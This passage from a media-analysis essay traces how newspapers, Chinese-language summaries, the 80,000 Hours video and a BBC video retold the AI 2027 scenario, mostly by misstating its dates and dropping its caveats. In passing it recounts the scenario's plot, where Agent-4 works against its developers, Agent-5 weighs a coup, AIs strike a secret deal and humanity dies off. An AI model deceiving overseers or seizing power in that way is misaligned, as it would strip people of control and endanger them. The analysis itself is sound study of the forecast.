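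This was a serious challenge to the scenario's pace, but only for the period after superintelligence arrives. Douthat deliberately set the arrival date aside, saying that he wanted to test the larger story "whether it happens in 2027 or 2037". That was reasonable for an hour-long interview, but it left the year in the headline unexamined, apart from one correction Kokotajlo volunteered.

### The five questions, and who changed what

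| Question | Roose's article | Lawfare's podcast | Douthat's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which event gets which date? | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 "or so"; extinction undated | Superhuman coder in early 2027 in the story, early 2028 as Kokotajlo's median | "Domination" in 2027 in the headline; superintelligence in 2027–28 in the conversation; extinction undated |
| How likely? | "We predict", with no probability for the date | A 50% mark and a range of later years | Flat in the headline, "may" in the introduction, "probably more like 2028" from Kokotajlo |
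| Both endings? | No, only a good and a bad 2030 | Yes | Yes |
| Whose forecast? | "The authors" | Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, partly separated | Kokotajlo's, though he often says "we" |
| Current? | Story's dates, without the later medians | Yes | Yes in the conversation, no in the headline |

Headline writers changed the scenario most, by moving the AI takeover to 2027. The interviewers made smaller changes: Roose attributed a single expectation to authors who disagreed with each other, and Douthat turned a later date for AI into a later date for the end of civilization. The forecast of superhuman AI by the end of 2027 came from Kokotajlo himself, who stated it to Roose in a quotable sentence. He also corrected it more often than anyone else, but he did so in long conversations, while the original sentence appeared in a newspaper article and a photo caption.

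### Retellings of the interview, and the vice president

The day after the interview, the Times sent out a newsletter by Douthat titled *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (Douthat, 2025). Its title turned the earlier headline's claim into a question, and Douthat noted that Kokotajlo thought reality would probably be different. He left out the remark about 2028. He gave three reasons to take the forecast seriously: AI had recently advanced faster than cautious forecasters predicted, slower progress would still bring milder versions of the same problems, and many of the people running the industry shared such visions. None of these reasons depends on the 2027 date, so Douthat was defending a much weaker claim than the newsletter's title suggested.

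Readers who saw only the Times's headlines got a confusing picture. A short post, *Radically unpredictable times* (UCSF NeuroAI Lab, 2025), set the interview's headline beside one that the Times ran a day later, "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon". By the end of May, the date was presented as even more definite. *What Will We Do With All That Free Time?* (RealClearBooks, 2025), a teaser that began from Douthat's interview, described AI 2027 as a report on how an AI "could conquer humanity by the year 2027". The word "could" is fair, but the date given for the conquest is again about three years too early.

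Douthat's next guest was JD Vance, the US vice president, whom he interviewed in Rome the day after Pope Leo XIV's inaugural mass. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), Douthat asked how likely Vance thought an AI-driven economic revolution was during the administration's term, and mentioned that his previous guest had prophesied imminent doom. Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", and added that he had not listened to the podcast. He named neither Kokotajlo nor AI 2027, but the context leaves little doubt that he meant them. He had therefore not heard Kokotajlo's remark about 2028, though the scenario's first footnote gives much the same information.

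Vance gave no date for AGI or superintelligence and neither endorsed nor rejected 2027. He expected a "relatively slow pace of change" in jobs. He pointed out that cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work, and he thought AI might let truck drivers sleep more and earn more. He worried more about teenagers growing attached to chatbots, and about a world that might "very soon" have no cybersecurity.

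Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and the United States could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. The committee in the story faces a similar choice in October 2027. Vance's remarks are good evidence that the scenario had reached the White House within seven weeks of publication, but not that he believed its timetable.

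## Chinese-language summaries in the first week

Chinese-language summaries of AI 2027 appeared within a day of its launch, six weeks before Douthat's interview. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong in 2025, covers nine of them. The researchers searched Chinese news sites, video platforms, discussion forums, microblogs and personal blogs, then used an AI search tool to find more. They focused on 4 to 7 April, the first few days after publication.

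The nine items are a news article carried by two mainstream outlets, a discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, two videos on Bilibili (roughly China's YouTube) and five blog posts. Most of the known audiences were tiny. The Bilibili videos had 105 and 844 views, and one of the blog posts had 24 after two weeks. But the Zhihu discussion had more than 155,000 views, and the article's readership is unknown outside the two outlets. The study concluded that engagement was uniformly low, which is hard to reconcile with the Zhihu figure.

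A larger survey, AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), draws on more than 60 mainland Chinese sources about four Western essays on advanced AI, including over 20 about AI 2027. It estimates that the AI 2027 coverage had probably reached more than a million readers. The survey was not fully independent of the scenario, since Lifland and Larsen commented on a draft. Nine items from one week can show what kinds of changes people made to the scenario, but not how common each change was or how many people saw it.

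### The article in Sina Finance and The Paper

AI Era (新智元), a technology account with millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat, posted the most prominent of the nine on 4 April, less than a day after the launch. Sina Finance, a large financial news site, and The Paper, a state media outlet, then republished it. The headline announced a doomsday timeline and continued, in the study's translation, "ASI Takes Over the World in 2027, Humans Become NPCs". ASI is artificial superintelligence, and NPCs (non-player characters) are the background figures in a video game.

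The headline went further than the article beneath it. The article's timeline has humans still in control in December 2027, with a few months of control left. In the race ending, Agent-5 might be able to attempt a coup that month, but it holds back because people could probably still switch it off. The headline's part about NPCs fits the scenario's 2029 better, when leaders and managers only pretend to do their jobs. The Times's headline writers made a similar change six weeks later with "Total A.I. Domination".

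The article opened with a condensed timeline of eight entries. The table sets them beside the chapters of the original. (FLOP is the number of calculations used to train a model.)

| Date | AI Era's list | The scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | The world's most expensive AI, at 10^27 FLOP | OpenBrain builds record data centres; 10^27 FLOP is the figure for its existing public model |
| Early 2026 | Programming becomes automated | Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster but is bad at even simple long tasks |
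| Late 2026 | AI replaces some jobs | AI takes some jobs and creates others |
| March 2027 | A breakthrough produces Agent-2 | Agent-3 arrives and automates coding; Agent-2 dates from January |
| June 2027 | AI improves itself and catches up with human researchers | AIs do most of the research, but the best humans still add value |
| July 2027 | AGI is achieved | OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI |
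| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses human AI researchers | The same |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 consolidates power; humans have a few months of control left | Race ending only: "probably the last month" in which humans could have kept control |

Several entries closely follow the chapter headings on the AI 2027 website, such as "The World's Most Expensive AI" and "AI Takes Some Jobs", so AI Era may have built the list largely from them. That would explain its worst mistake, which was to put automated programming about a year too early. The early 2026 chapter is headed "Coding Automation", but it describes the beginning of a process that takes another year. AI Era also left out the superhuman coder of March 2027, the milestone the authors' timelines supplement was about.

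Apart from that and the misplaced Agent-2, the dates are right. But even with every entry corrected, the list would still read as a countdown because of what it leaves out. The race version of the story has 17 dated chapters up to the end of 2027, and AI Era used eight.

One of the missing chapters is October 2027, when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The list goes straight from Agent-4 in September to Agent-5 in December, as if one led to the other automatically. It also skips April 2027, when OpenBrain's safety team tries and fails to work out whether Agent-3 has the goals it was supposed to have. Without that chapter, a reader has little idea why a more capable AI would want power.

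The summaries also left out the authors' warnings about their own dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues put these in boxes between the chapters, where someone collecting headings would miss them. A box just before January 2027 explains that the forecast up to the end of 2026 is much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends. During 2027, the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything. The authors call this pace roughly their median guess, but they think it could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. The same progress could therefore end anywhere from the middle of March 2027 to about the end of 2031, a range that is hard to fit into a list with one date per line.

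At the October vote, AI 2027 includes a second box that compares forecasting from there on to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. The authors say they are "not particularly attached" to this version of events and would like readers to write their own branches. AI Era's list presents its last entry, which comes after this warning, in the same way as the entry for late 2025.

### The missing references to China

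AI Era removed every reference to China from its timeline, including the chapters "China Wakes Up" (mid-2026) and "China Steals Agent-2" (February 2027). This changes the story's argument, because OpenBrain's main reason for continuing to use Agent-4 is that China is only two months behind. Without China, the timetable seems to depend only on the technology, but in the original it also depends on decisions by the US and Chinese governments.

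The study's authors thought self-censorship was the likely cause, though they could not tell whether the writer, an editor or someone higher up had made the decision. The AI 2027 website remained accessible in China, but that is weak evidence of official tolerance. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that the country's firewall uses a list of blocked sites, and that even popular new sites can take months to be added. AI Frontiers also attributes such omissions mostly to individual writers and editors, and suggests a less political motive, which is that their readers care more about new technology than about geopolitics. Another commenter thought the theft of Agent-2 would strike Chinese readers as more "China bad" noise and put them off the rest.

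Going by the study's descriptions, five of the nine items mention China's rivalry with the United States, though removing China completely was also common. In the larger AI Frontiers sample, 60% of the sources on AI 2027 mentioned the rivalry.

### The critics at the end

The article ended by reporting that some AI experts found AI 2027 neither scientific nor realistic, and it cited Ali Farhadi and Kevin Roose. It also described some of the team's views as extreme, such as Kokotajlo's estimate of a 70% chance that AI would destroy humanity.

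AI Era probably took all of this material from Roose's New York Times article, which The Star reprinted, but it changed a few details. It turned one expert, Farhadi, into several, and counted Roose as a critic although he had found the exercise worthwhile. According to the study, AI Era also presented Kokotajlo's 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity as a 70% chance of destruction alone.

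Quoting critics helps, but it does not make up for the conditions that the list left out. The article describes a takeover in 2027 as the authors' prediction and includes other people's disagreement, but it omits the authors' own doubts about 2027 and their second ending.

### The 76-page report

AI Era's headline also called AI 2027 a 76-page document, though it has 71 pages. Several of the nine items repeat the mistake, including a 6 April post on Yumiok, a small site.

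The shared error in the page count is good evidence that some of the writers took details from one another or from a common source, since two people counting separately would be unlikely to get the same wrong number. The number of summaries is therefore a poor guide to how many people read the scenario independently and took the same dates from it.

The items also tend to pick the same milestones, according to the study. This is weaker evidence of copying, because anyone skimming the same chapter headings would choose similar ones. A Tencent News post by the blogger Liu Pangpang and AI Era's list both have programming fully automated in early 2026. But Liu also lists China waking up in mid-2026, joking that it had surely woken up already, and that entry isn't in AI Era's list. Liu and AI Era could easily have misread the same heading separately.

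The wrong page count does not show who copied whom. AI Era is an obvious candidate for the source because it published early and had a huge following, but it could have taken the number from someone else. The number might even have come from saving the long web page as a PDF, which can produce a different length from the official file. Those who copied the number may still have opened the original. According to *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, all nine items appear to draw directly on the English text, and many link to it. The wrong page count is also not evidence that the dates are wrong, because people can copy a date accurately from someone else's summary.

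### What longer and shorter retellings kept

The most thorough of the nine was a long post by Liu Wei on a personal blog called "Let's Make AGI Real". Liu restored much of the context that AI Era had removed. He covered the Chinese theft and the race, lightly disguising China as "East Big", and argued that the authors had overlooked limits on energy and data. He also compared their timeline with slower forecasts, including those on Metaculus and in surveys of AI researchers, which gave readers a way to judge the date.

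Liu had plenty of space and evident doubts about the timing, yet he left out the slowdown ending. The study describes his account as following the race branch through October 2027, although the account also mentions the secret deal between the American and Chinese AIs, which comes in 2028. According to the study, the omission made the outcome seem inevitable. That is probably true for readers who don't know that the story has two endings.

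The most faithful retelling was a blogger's short post on Juejin, a site for programmers, which had 24 views. The post was titled "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article" and covered the race, the stolen model, Taiwan and both endings.

The study's authors believe the science fiction label let the blogger discuss politically sensitive subjects. Readers could tell from the label that the plot wasn't settled, but not that AI 2027's authors had attached real forecasts to it. A Weibo post from an account affiliated with Peking University instead presented AI 2027 as a serious projection and decidedly not science fiction. Both descriptions conveyed only part of what AI 2027's authors meant by a "scenario forecast".

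Leaving out one ending did not always make a retelling gloomier. One of the Bilibili videos told the story through the slowdown ending and left viewers to look up the race ending themselves. The other was a 46-minute excerpt, with Chinese subtitles, from a three-hour podcast interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. It included the sections on forecasts and the intelligence explosion but not the later ones on China and misalignment. The study suggests an editorial preference, although the uploader kept the first four sections in order and may have just stopped there. Either way, Chinese viewers heard Kokotajlo and Alexander explain how fast they expected AI to advance, but not why they thought it dangerous.

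Zhihu users argued about the quality of the forecast under a question posted on 4 April, which drew at least 36 answers. One user thought that unstable geopolitics and human behaviour could throw off the timeline. Others dismissed the scenario as "semi-science fiction", possibly written to influence American policy, while another took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up. Many objected to China's role as the antagonist, and one asked why former OpenAI employees should hate China when, by this user's figure, 28% of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants. The thread had the largest known audience of the nine items, which means that many Chinese readers saw the date disputed.

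Some later coverage in Chinese was brief but still made clear that the outcome depended on what people decided to do. A columnist wrote in Business Weekly Taiwan on 24 April that AI could escape human control by 2030 if governments and companies race ahead, and that sustained safety research can prevent it. The columnist posted an English version under the LessWrong copy of the study. A year later, Zhang (2026), in *AI末日论* ("The AI doomsday theory"), retold the extinction scene for Science and Technology Daily, an official Chinese newspaper. Zhang set it in 2035 instead of the scenario's mid-2030 and had the AI keep a few people as pets. But the article quotes several sceptics and ends with the scenario's other path, in which more oversight and safety research could delay or avert the danger.

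## The 80,000 Hours video "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence"

On 9 July 2025 a new YouTube channel, AI in Context, released *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), a video of about 35 minutes that retells AI 2027 and then discusses it. The makers expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but by March 2026 it had more than 10 million. AI 2027 had reportedly drawn almost a million visitors to its website in the first few weeks.

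The video avoids several mistakes in the Times's headlines and AI Era's list. The host describes both endings, puts no date on human extinction and gives time to experts who expect AI to take longer. But he never mentions that Kokotajlo's median forecast was later than the story's dates, and most of his caveats come long after the average view has ended.

### Who made it and why

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers addressing large global problems, created the channel AI in Context to make films about AI risk. Aric Floyd, a former actor, is the host. In the launch post, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Chana Messinger and Floyd explained that they wanted to begin with a story that would hold people who didn't yet know the channel or trust its views. They thought a direct argument that AI might threaten humanity would depend more on trust they hadn't earned.

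80,000 Hours wanted viewers to conclude that superintelligence is plausible, might come soon, might shape the coming decades, and is not on track to go well. None of these ideas depends on superintelligence arriving in 2027.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had the opposite intuition, that a specific set of predictions requires more trust than an abstract argument with its assumptions laid out. Both views could be right. Viewers need little trust to keep watching a good story, but when deciding whether to believe its dates, they have to rely on the storyteller, because the story doesn't show where the dates came from.

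The video took about nine weeks to make. Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, put the direct costs at about $50,000 and the staff time at about 450 hours, for a total of roughly $160,000. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, had earlier reported $126,000, using figures from Floyd. The direct costs are nearly the same in both, so the gap comes from the value placed on staff time. If the hours were the same, the first estimate valued staff time at about $240 an hour and the second at about $170. At the higher total, the video cost 11 cents per hour of viewing.

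80,000 Hours' newsletter, which has more than 500,000 subscribers, gave the video an early boost. The video had 178,000 views on its third day. In December 2025, Messinger counted 8.9 million views, 35,000 comments and about 197,000 new subscribers. Of the viewers who rated it, 97.3% liked it. Messinger thought the topic was probably a major reason for the video's success, because other people's videos about AI 2027 had also done unusually well.

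The team also kept testing titles and thumbnails after the launch, which Messinger called crucial. According to *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, the team makes dozens of thumbnails for each video, most of them after release, and runs each test for about six hours. The title they used contains no year and would fit equally well if superintelligence were ten years away, although this kind of testing could easily have pushed them towards a title about doom in 2027.

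80,000 Hours was mostly careful in describing the video, too. Its newsletter piece announcing the video, *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, calls AI 2027 a "possible future" in which AI transforms the world by 2027, and later one of the most detailed and influential AI forecasts to date. The blurb in *Our videos* offers a glimpse of "the urgent scenario experts think could unfold". "Could" is right, but "experts" suggests a view shared across the profession, when the scenario came from a small team with quite different timelines.

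### The first minute

Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview* is an automatic transcript of the video. It transcribes Kokotajlo as "Cocatello" and OpenBrain as "Open Brand" in one place, so it may also get small words wrong elsewhere.

Floyd begins with AI 2027's claim that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. He then says that Kokotajlo sat down to write "a month-by-month prediction of the next few years" and that the world listened. A little over a minute in, he adds a spoiler: "it predicts the extinction of the human race unless we make different choices."

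This is a reasonable summary of the plot, since "unless we make different choices" accounts for the second ending. AI Era's list had no such condition. But "predicts" is too strong for what the authors believed, because many of them thought extinction was only about as likely as not.

Floyd also presents Kokotajlo as known for being "very early and very right" about AI. Floyd's examples from the 2021 story, including $100 million training runs and controls on chip exports, closely match a list on the AI 2027 website. But he leaves out that Kokotajlo and colleagues concede in the same passage that the 2021 story "got many things wrong".

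He then cites two prominent readers. One is JD Vance, shown in a clip telling Douthat that he read the paper. Vance didn't endorse the timetable in that interview, but a viewer would not know that. The other is "the world's most cited computer scientist", evidently Yoshua Bengio. Bengio did recommend the scenario, in a comment quoted on the scenario's website that includes the words "Nobody has a crystal ball".

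### How the story changes in the telling

Floyd makes it clear that he is telling a story. He says "the scenario imagines" early on and "in this scenario" several times. He narrates events from 2027 onwards mostly in the present tense, as AI 2027 does, but pauses the story to explain feedback loops or how AI companies train their models. At one point he warns viewers that they are getting a "God's eye view" of events that the public in the story would hardly see.

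Most of the plot survives intact, including the superhuman coder in March 2027, the stolen model and both 6–4 votes. A few events change.

| Event | Floyd's narration | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in late 2026 | AI replaces more and more jobs, of nearly any kind done on a computer; major protests across the US | AI takes some jobs and creates others; junior programmers struggle; 10,000 people protest in Washington |
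| US–China treaty in the race ending | 2028 | 2029 |
| Human extinction | No date; AI gradually takes over resources, and humans are in the way | Mid-2030, with biological weapons |

The first change makes the near future more dramatic, and viewers could soon check that part of the scenario for themselves. Floyd says the jobs at risk probably include "yours". The error in the treaty date is the same one Lifland made on AXRP.

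The most important part of the retelling is how it handles extinction. Floyd says there is "no sudden apocalypse" and that the AI doesn't set out to wipe people out. Humanity eventually dies off because something more powerful wants the space, as chimpanzees did where Kinshasa now stands. This is gentler than the original, and the narration gives no date for the extinction. Viewers may still infer one, because the last year Floyd mentions before it is 2028 and the scenario has 2027 in its name. In the comments under the launch post, one person who liked the video complained that stories like this sensationalize AI risk as "AI by 2027 we're all gonna die". That is only one comment, but it shows that a viewer can attach the title's year to the deaths.

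Floyd also tells viewers that one forecast has already come true. The scenario has companies releasing AI agents in mid-2025, and he says that OpenAI and Anthropic released their "first agents" in May. These weren't the first, because OpenAI had already released Operator, and the scenario describes the agents of mid-2025 as more advanced than "previous iterations like Operator". The forecast was still broadly right, but a forecast that existing products would improve within a few months is weak evidence for one about superintelligence two years later.

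Like AI Era, Floyd leaves out the boxes in which AI 2027 warns that its forecast is much less certain after 2026. He in effect treats the first confirmation as support for the whole timeline and gives viewers no reason to trust the later months less.

The first real caveat comes about 60% of the way through, at the committee vote. Floyd asks viewers to pause and decide how they would vote. The video then cuts to an interview with one of the scenario's authors, almost certainly Kokotajlo. He describes the future as a "branching structure" of possible outcomes and says his team could write only one, or "one and a half" counting the second ending. Floyd introduces the race ending as the authors' best guess about what happens after the vote. This part of the video conveys what a scenario is better than anything in Roose's article, and it presents the outcome as depending on a decision.

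### What comes after the story

About four-fifths of the way through the video, after both endings, Floyd says he thinks it "very unlikely" that events will unfold exactly as AI 2027 describes. He calls the scenario "not prophecy", but finds it plausible enough to worry about. He doesn't want to accept it uncritically, so he turns to people who disagree.

Two of the objections are about the scenario's endings rather than its dates. One speaker finds the slowdown ending too optimistic, because in it people slow down a little and ask AIs to solve the safety problem, and this works. Another says the public would never accept either ending unless democracy had already collapsed.

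The other two are about timing. One speaker has heard for 12 to 15 years that AGI is just around the corner and expects it to take at least another decade, probably much more. The other expects the step from automated research engineering to vastly superhuman AI to take longer than in the story, and guesses "more like 2031".

The video never mentions Kokotajlo's median forecast, and 2028 appears only as a date in the plot. He had volunteered that later date to Douthat in May, and the video's makers filmed him, so they could easily have asked him about it.

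When the scenario came out, Lifland's own median for AGI was about 2031. One sceptic in the video also guesses 2031, though that speaker may have had a different milestone in mind. The authors disagreed about dates among themselves as well as with their critics. Because the video omits this and presents the speaker as disagreeing with what "they" describe, a viewer will naturally assume that the authors expect 2027 and outside experts expect something later.

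Floyd then says that none of these experts doubts that a wild future is coming, and that they disagree only about whether today's kindergarteners will finish college first. A child who was in kindergarten in 2025 would graduate in about 2042, so this wide range conveys the uncertainty much more honestly than the single year in the scenario's title. He also reads a passage by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who argues that people shouldn't dismiss superintelligence as science fiction when even many sceptical experts think it might arrive in the next decade or two.

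Floyd's first takeaway is that "AGI could be here soon". He argues that no grand discovery or fundamental problem seems to stand in the way, and he accepts that surprises will make parts of the scenario false. By the end, he is defending a claim that doesn't depend on 2027. Someone who watches the whole video should understand that the plot is one possibility and that experts disagree about its speed. They won't learn how likely anyone thinks it is, because the narration includes no probabilities.

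### How much of it people watched

By December 2025, people had spent about 1.4 million hours watching the video, over 8.9 million views:

1,400,000 hours × 60 ÷ 8,900,000 views ≈ 9.4 minutes per view

This is close to Messinger's figure for the average view, 29% of the video, or about 10 minutes. If Floyd speaks at a steady pace, a viewer who stops at 9.4 minutes has reached around January 2027 in the story, when OpenBrain is training Agent-2 and the superhuman coder hasn't arrived yet. The remark about branching futures comes at about minute 21, and "not prophecy" at about minute 28.

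An average can hide very different audiences. If every viewer left after 9.4 minutes, nobody would have heard the caveats. But the average would be the same if one viewer in five watched all 35 minutes and the other four left after three:

0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 3 = 9.4 minutes

The second pattern is probably closer to the truth, since online videos tend to lose many viewers almost at once. Messinger didn't publish a retention graph, which would show how many viewers were left at each minute, but the average watch time of 9.4 minutes limits how many views could have reached the "not prophecy" remark at minute 28. If we ignore people who skipped ahead, each view that got that far lasted at least 28 minutes, so the average would be above 9.4 minutes if more than 34% of views had done so. At most about 3 million of the 8.9 million views therefore included the remark.

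If one viewer in five stayed to the end, about 1.8 million views would have included every caveat. That is more than the number of people who visited the AI 2027 website in its first weeks, many of whom presumably didn't open the first footnote. The video may have told more people that the scenario was uncertain than AI 2027 did. But several million people heard little more than the line about extinction.

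Abramovitch and Austin assumed, after talking to creators, that a typical viewer watches about 33% of a video, and longer videos tend to do worse. The low average therefore doesn't mean that people found this video dull. Any 35-minute video will lose most of its audience before the end, so the order of its material matters.

The video's makers had a good reason for putting the criticism last. Messinger believes the video worked partly because it was a story, which kept people watching, and a host who kept disputing the dates would spoil that. But Floyd interrupts the story several times for explanations that take a minute or more. He could have taken five seconds near the start to say that the lead author now thought 2028 more likely, without hurting the story.

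### The critics and the makers' response

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the video lacked three caveats that any discussion of AI 2027 should put up front. The first was that the scenario depends on its authors' intuitions, so people who don't share them have no particular reason to accept its conclusions. The criticism is largely fair. Floyd calls AI 2027 "thoroughly researched" in his first few sentences. One speaker does say that nobody knows how all the trends interact, and another says that no trend shows when full automation will arrive, but neither makes it clear that the dates came first from Kokotajlo's judgement. Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a similar caveat to their timelines supplement five months later.

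The critic also wanted viewers to know about titotal's complaint that the timelines model gives early dates almost regardless of the data put into it. titotal published on 19 June, less than three weeks before the video came out. Editing took about four and a half weeks, so the main shoot was already over by then. The makers could still have added a line, because by Messinger's account they were revising the script and recording new voiceovers until the last minute.

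The third caveat concerned METR's graph of AI time horizons, whose methods other researchers had criticized. The critic thought AI 2027 was based largely on extending that graph, which overstates the graph's role. Only one of the supplement's two models was based on it, and the team had settled the story's dates before doing most of that work.

The same critic thought the video implied that most AI experts agreed with the scenario's main assumptions, and cited two surveys as evidence that most did not. In a 2025 survey by a professional association of AI researchers, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. In a survey from late 2023, researchers' median dates for AGI were 20 to 90 years later than the scenario's, depending on how AGI was defined.

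The critic has found a real problem. Floyd's claim that no fundamental discovery seems to be missing is close to the opposite of what the 76% believed, and the medians in the older survey, roughly 2047 to 2117, all fall after his kindergarteners have left college. The surveys show that he described a narrower disagreement than the one that existed. He was careful to say "none of these experts", meaning the ones in the film, but the film's makers had chosen them. The surveys don't show that Floyd was wrong about AI because, as the critic admits, such surveys aren't necessarily reliable, and researchers have often been surprised by how fast AI improves.

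Another forum user showed the video to some friends, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom. This user also pointed out that Messinger's retrospective lists "too speculative" among viewers' complaints without discussing whether that complaint was true. The list also includes fear-mongering, the framing of the US against China, and too much faith in what language models can do. Messinger mentions a separate critique by Matt Reardon, who objected mainly that the video didn't make an argument.

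The makers came closest to answering their critics with their third long video, in March 2026, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Messinger and Floyd (2026) wrote in *New Video* that their first two videos had circled around their central message, and that they wanted to go through a whole argument for worrying about AI at least once. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) describes the earlier video as having explored "a specific scenario" of how AI might unfold. That wording is more modest than "month-by-month prediction" and addresses Reardon's point, but not the complaint about missing caveats.

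Supporters of the video mostly praise its emotional effect. One LessWrong reader who had already read AI 2027 found the video more moving than the text. Another person, who had been avoiding the scenario to protect their mental health, said that Floyd's manner and the video's style got them through it. The makers wanted a wide audience to take superintelligence seriously, and these reactions are successes whether or not viewers believe the 2027 date.

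Nobody knows what the other millions of viewers concluded. Messinger wrote that the team lacked good data on who was watching or whether the video changed what they did. When a reader asked how the team would measure success, Messinger agreed that they hadn't yet found a measure and called this their biggest open question. Abramovitch and Austin included a score for how well each channel gets its message across, but the scores were one person's judgement. The scores also combined clarity with the importance of the message, so they can't show whether viewers understood the dates.

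### The authors' part

AI 2027's authors link to the video under "Watch" on their website, and Kokotajlo gave the makers an interview. Messinger describes getting feedback on scripts from colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers, but doesn't say whether any of AI 2027's authors were among them. As far as the makers' accounts show, they are responsible for the wording, rather than AI 2027's authors.

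Bengio and Toner, two of the outside voices in the video, had reviewed drafts of AI 2027, and the AI Futures Project thanks them for it. A viewer who hears that the world "sat up and listened" would probably picture people who first saw the scenario after it was published. Bengio's and Toner's opinions still have value, and the project's list of reviewers also includes Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of claims that AGI is near.

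The "Watch" link became more awkward in November 2025, when AI 2027 added the note about its authors' medians to the foreword. Readers of the website can now see that 2027 was only the most likely year, but those who click through to the video instead get the story and both endings without that correction.

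## The BBC video and the Species video

Three weeks after 80,000 Hours released its film, the BBC published a much shorter one about AI 2027. The BBC told viewers early on that the scenario was controversial, interviewed a critic and one of the authors, and included both endings. It also misstated the scenario's date for human extinction. An independent YouTuber, Drew Spartz, had already released a 38-minute adaptation with the word "scenario" in its title, and by late August 2025 it had nearly three million views.

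### When the BBC says humanity dies

BBC World Service released its eight-minute video *AI2027* on 1 August 2025. Its full title includes the question "Is this how AI might destroy humanity?", but the description under the video is less tentative. It presents AI 2027 as a research paper "predicting that artificial intelligence will go rogue in 2027" and cause extinction within a decade.

The part about 2027 summarizes the plot fairly. Agent-4 is already working against OpenBrain when the story splits in October 2027, so an AI goes rogue in both endings. Extinction happens in only one of them, and the description mentions the other only in its list of chapters, as "the alternative ending".

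The BBC's Pidgin service, which serves West Africa, ran an article on the same story, *Na so AI fit take destroy human beings for 2027?* In India, Kanchwala (2025) recommended the video in the Free Press Journal three days after it appeared, in an article titled *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?* The retellings give different dates for the same event, with 2027 in the Pidgin headline and "the next ten years" in the Free Press Journal's.

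| Where | When humanity dies |
|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | Mid-2030 |
| BBC video, description | Within a decade |
| BBC video, opening narration | Within five years of a utopia "about a decade from now", so by about 2040 |
| BBC video, later narration | The mid-2030s |
| BBC video, chapter title | 2035 |
| BBC Pidgin article, headline | 2027, as a question |
| BBC Pidgin article, text | Mid-2030 |
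| Free Press Journal | By 2037 |

The main mistake probably came from adding an "s" to a date. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the AI releases its biological weapons "in mid-2030", but the narrator of BBC World Service's *AI2027* says "in the mid-2030s". Whoever wrote the chapter titles seems to have rounded that to 2035. Kanchwala probably got 2037 by adding the "decade" in the description to 2027.

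The narration is also inconsistent. The narrator first says humans could still be alive in the late 2030s, but a few minutes later says they are gone by the middle of that decade and that by 2040 the AI is sending copies of itself into space. The Pidgin article gives the right date in its text, but its headline is a question about whether AI could destroy human beings in 2027. It also has a picture of a hospital captioned as an AI utopia in 2035, which could only fit the slowdown ending, and the article leaves that ending out.

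Most of these errors make the scenario less alarming because they give humanity several more years, so the video's wrong date looks like carelessness rather than an attempt to frighten people. The Times and Pidgin headlines, by contrast, made the scenario more alarming. The wrong date still matters because the authors wanted to make concrete predictions that people could check later, and someone who remembers 2035 from the BBC will check the wrong year.

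The later date also appears elsewhere. The NESS (2026), the blog of the New England Skeptical Society, has the scenario ending "by the mid 2030s", and an article in China's Science and Technology Daily put the extinction in 2035. Either writer might have taken the date from the BBC or misread the original in the same way. The NESS calls the story a worst case and says that the authors didn't necessarily intend a hard prediction. That is too generous, since they called it their best guess and said their goal was predictive accuracy.

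### What the BBC says about likelihood

The narrator nearly always makes clear that the events come from the paper. In the retelling, the narrator says six times that the paper or its authors "predict" something and three times that they "imagine" something. The narrator uses "imagines" for the extinction scene, but says in the opening that the authors "predict that within five years of this, humanity will be wiped out". "Predict" is a reasonable word, since the authors used it themselves. But the video doesn't give a probability for any event or mention that the authors' medians were later than 2027.

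That omission was more serious in August 2025 than it would have been in April, because Lifland had revised his model in June and its medians for a superhuman coder were now 2029 and 2030. Thomas Larsen, another author, appears in the BBC video but speaks only about the slowdown ending. The video attributes a single prediction to "a group of AI researchers" and doesn't mention how much they disagreed on the timing.

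The critic, American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, calls the scenario "not impossible, but extremely unlikely to happen soon". He likes how vivid it is because that makes people think, and he is happy for them to treat it as a reason to ask whether regulation and international treaties are adequate. He doubts that events will happen "the way they laid it out". In the Pidgin article, he adds that AI raises more serious issues than extinction, such as its effect on jobs. Neither the video nor the article mentions that Marcus reviewed AI 2027 before publication.

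Marcus distinguishes between treating the scenario as a warning and treating it as a specific forecast, but he calls the whole story "extremely unlikely" without assessing its parts separately. AI 2027's authors would agree that the exact story was unlikely, but they disagree with him about whether AI could automate its own research within a few years. A viewer can't tell from the video how far apart they are on that.

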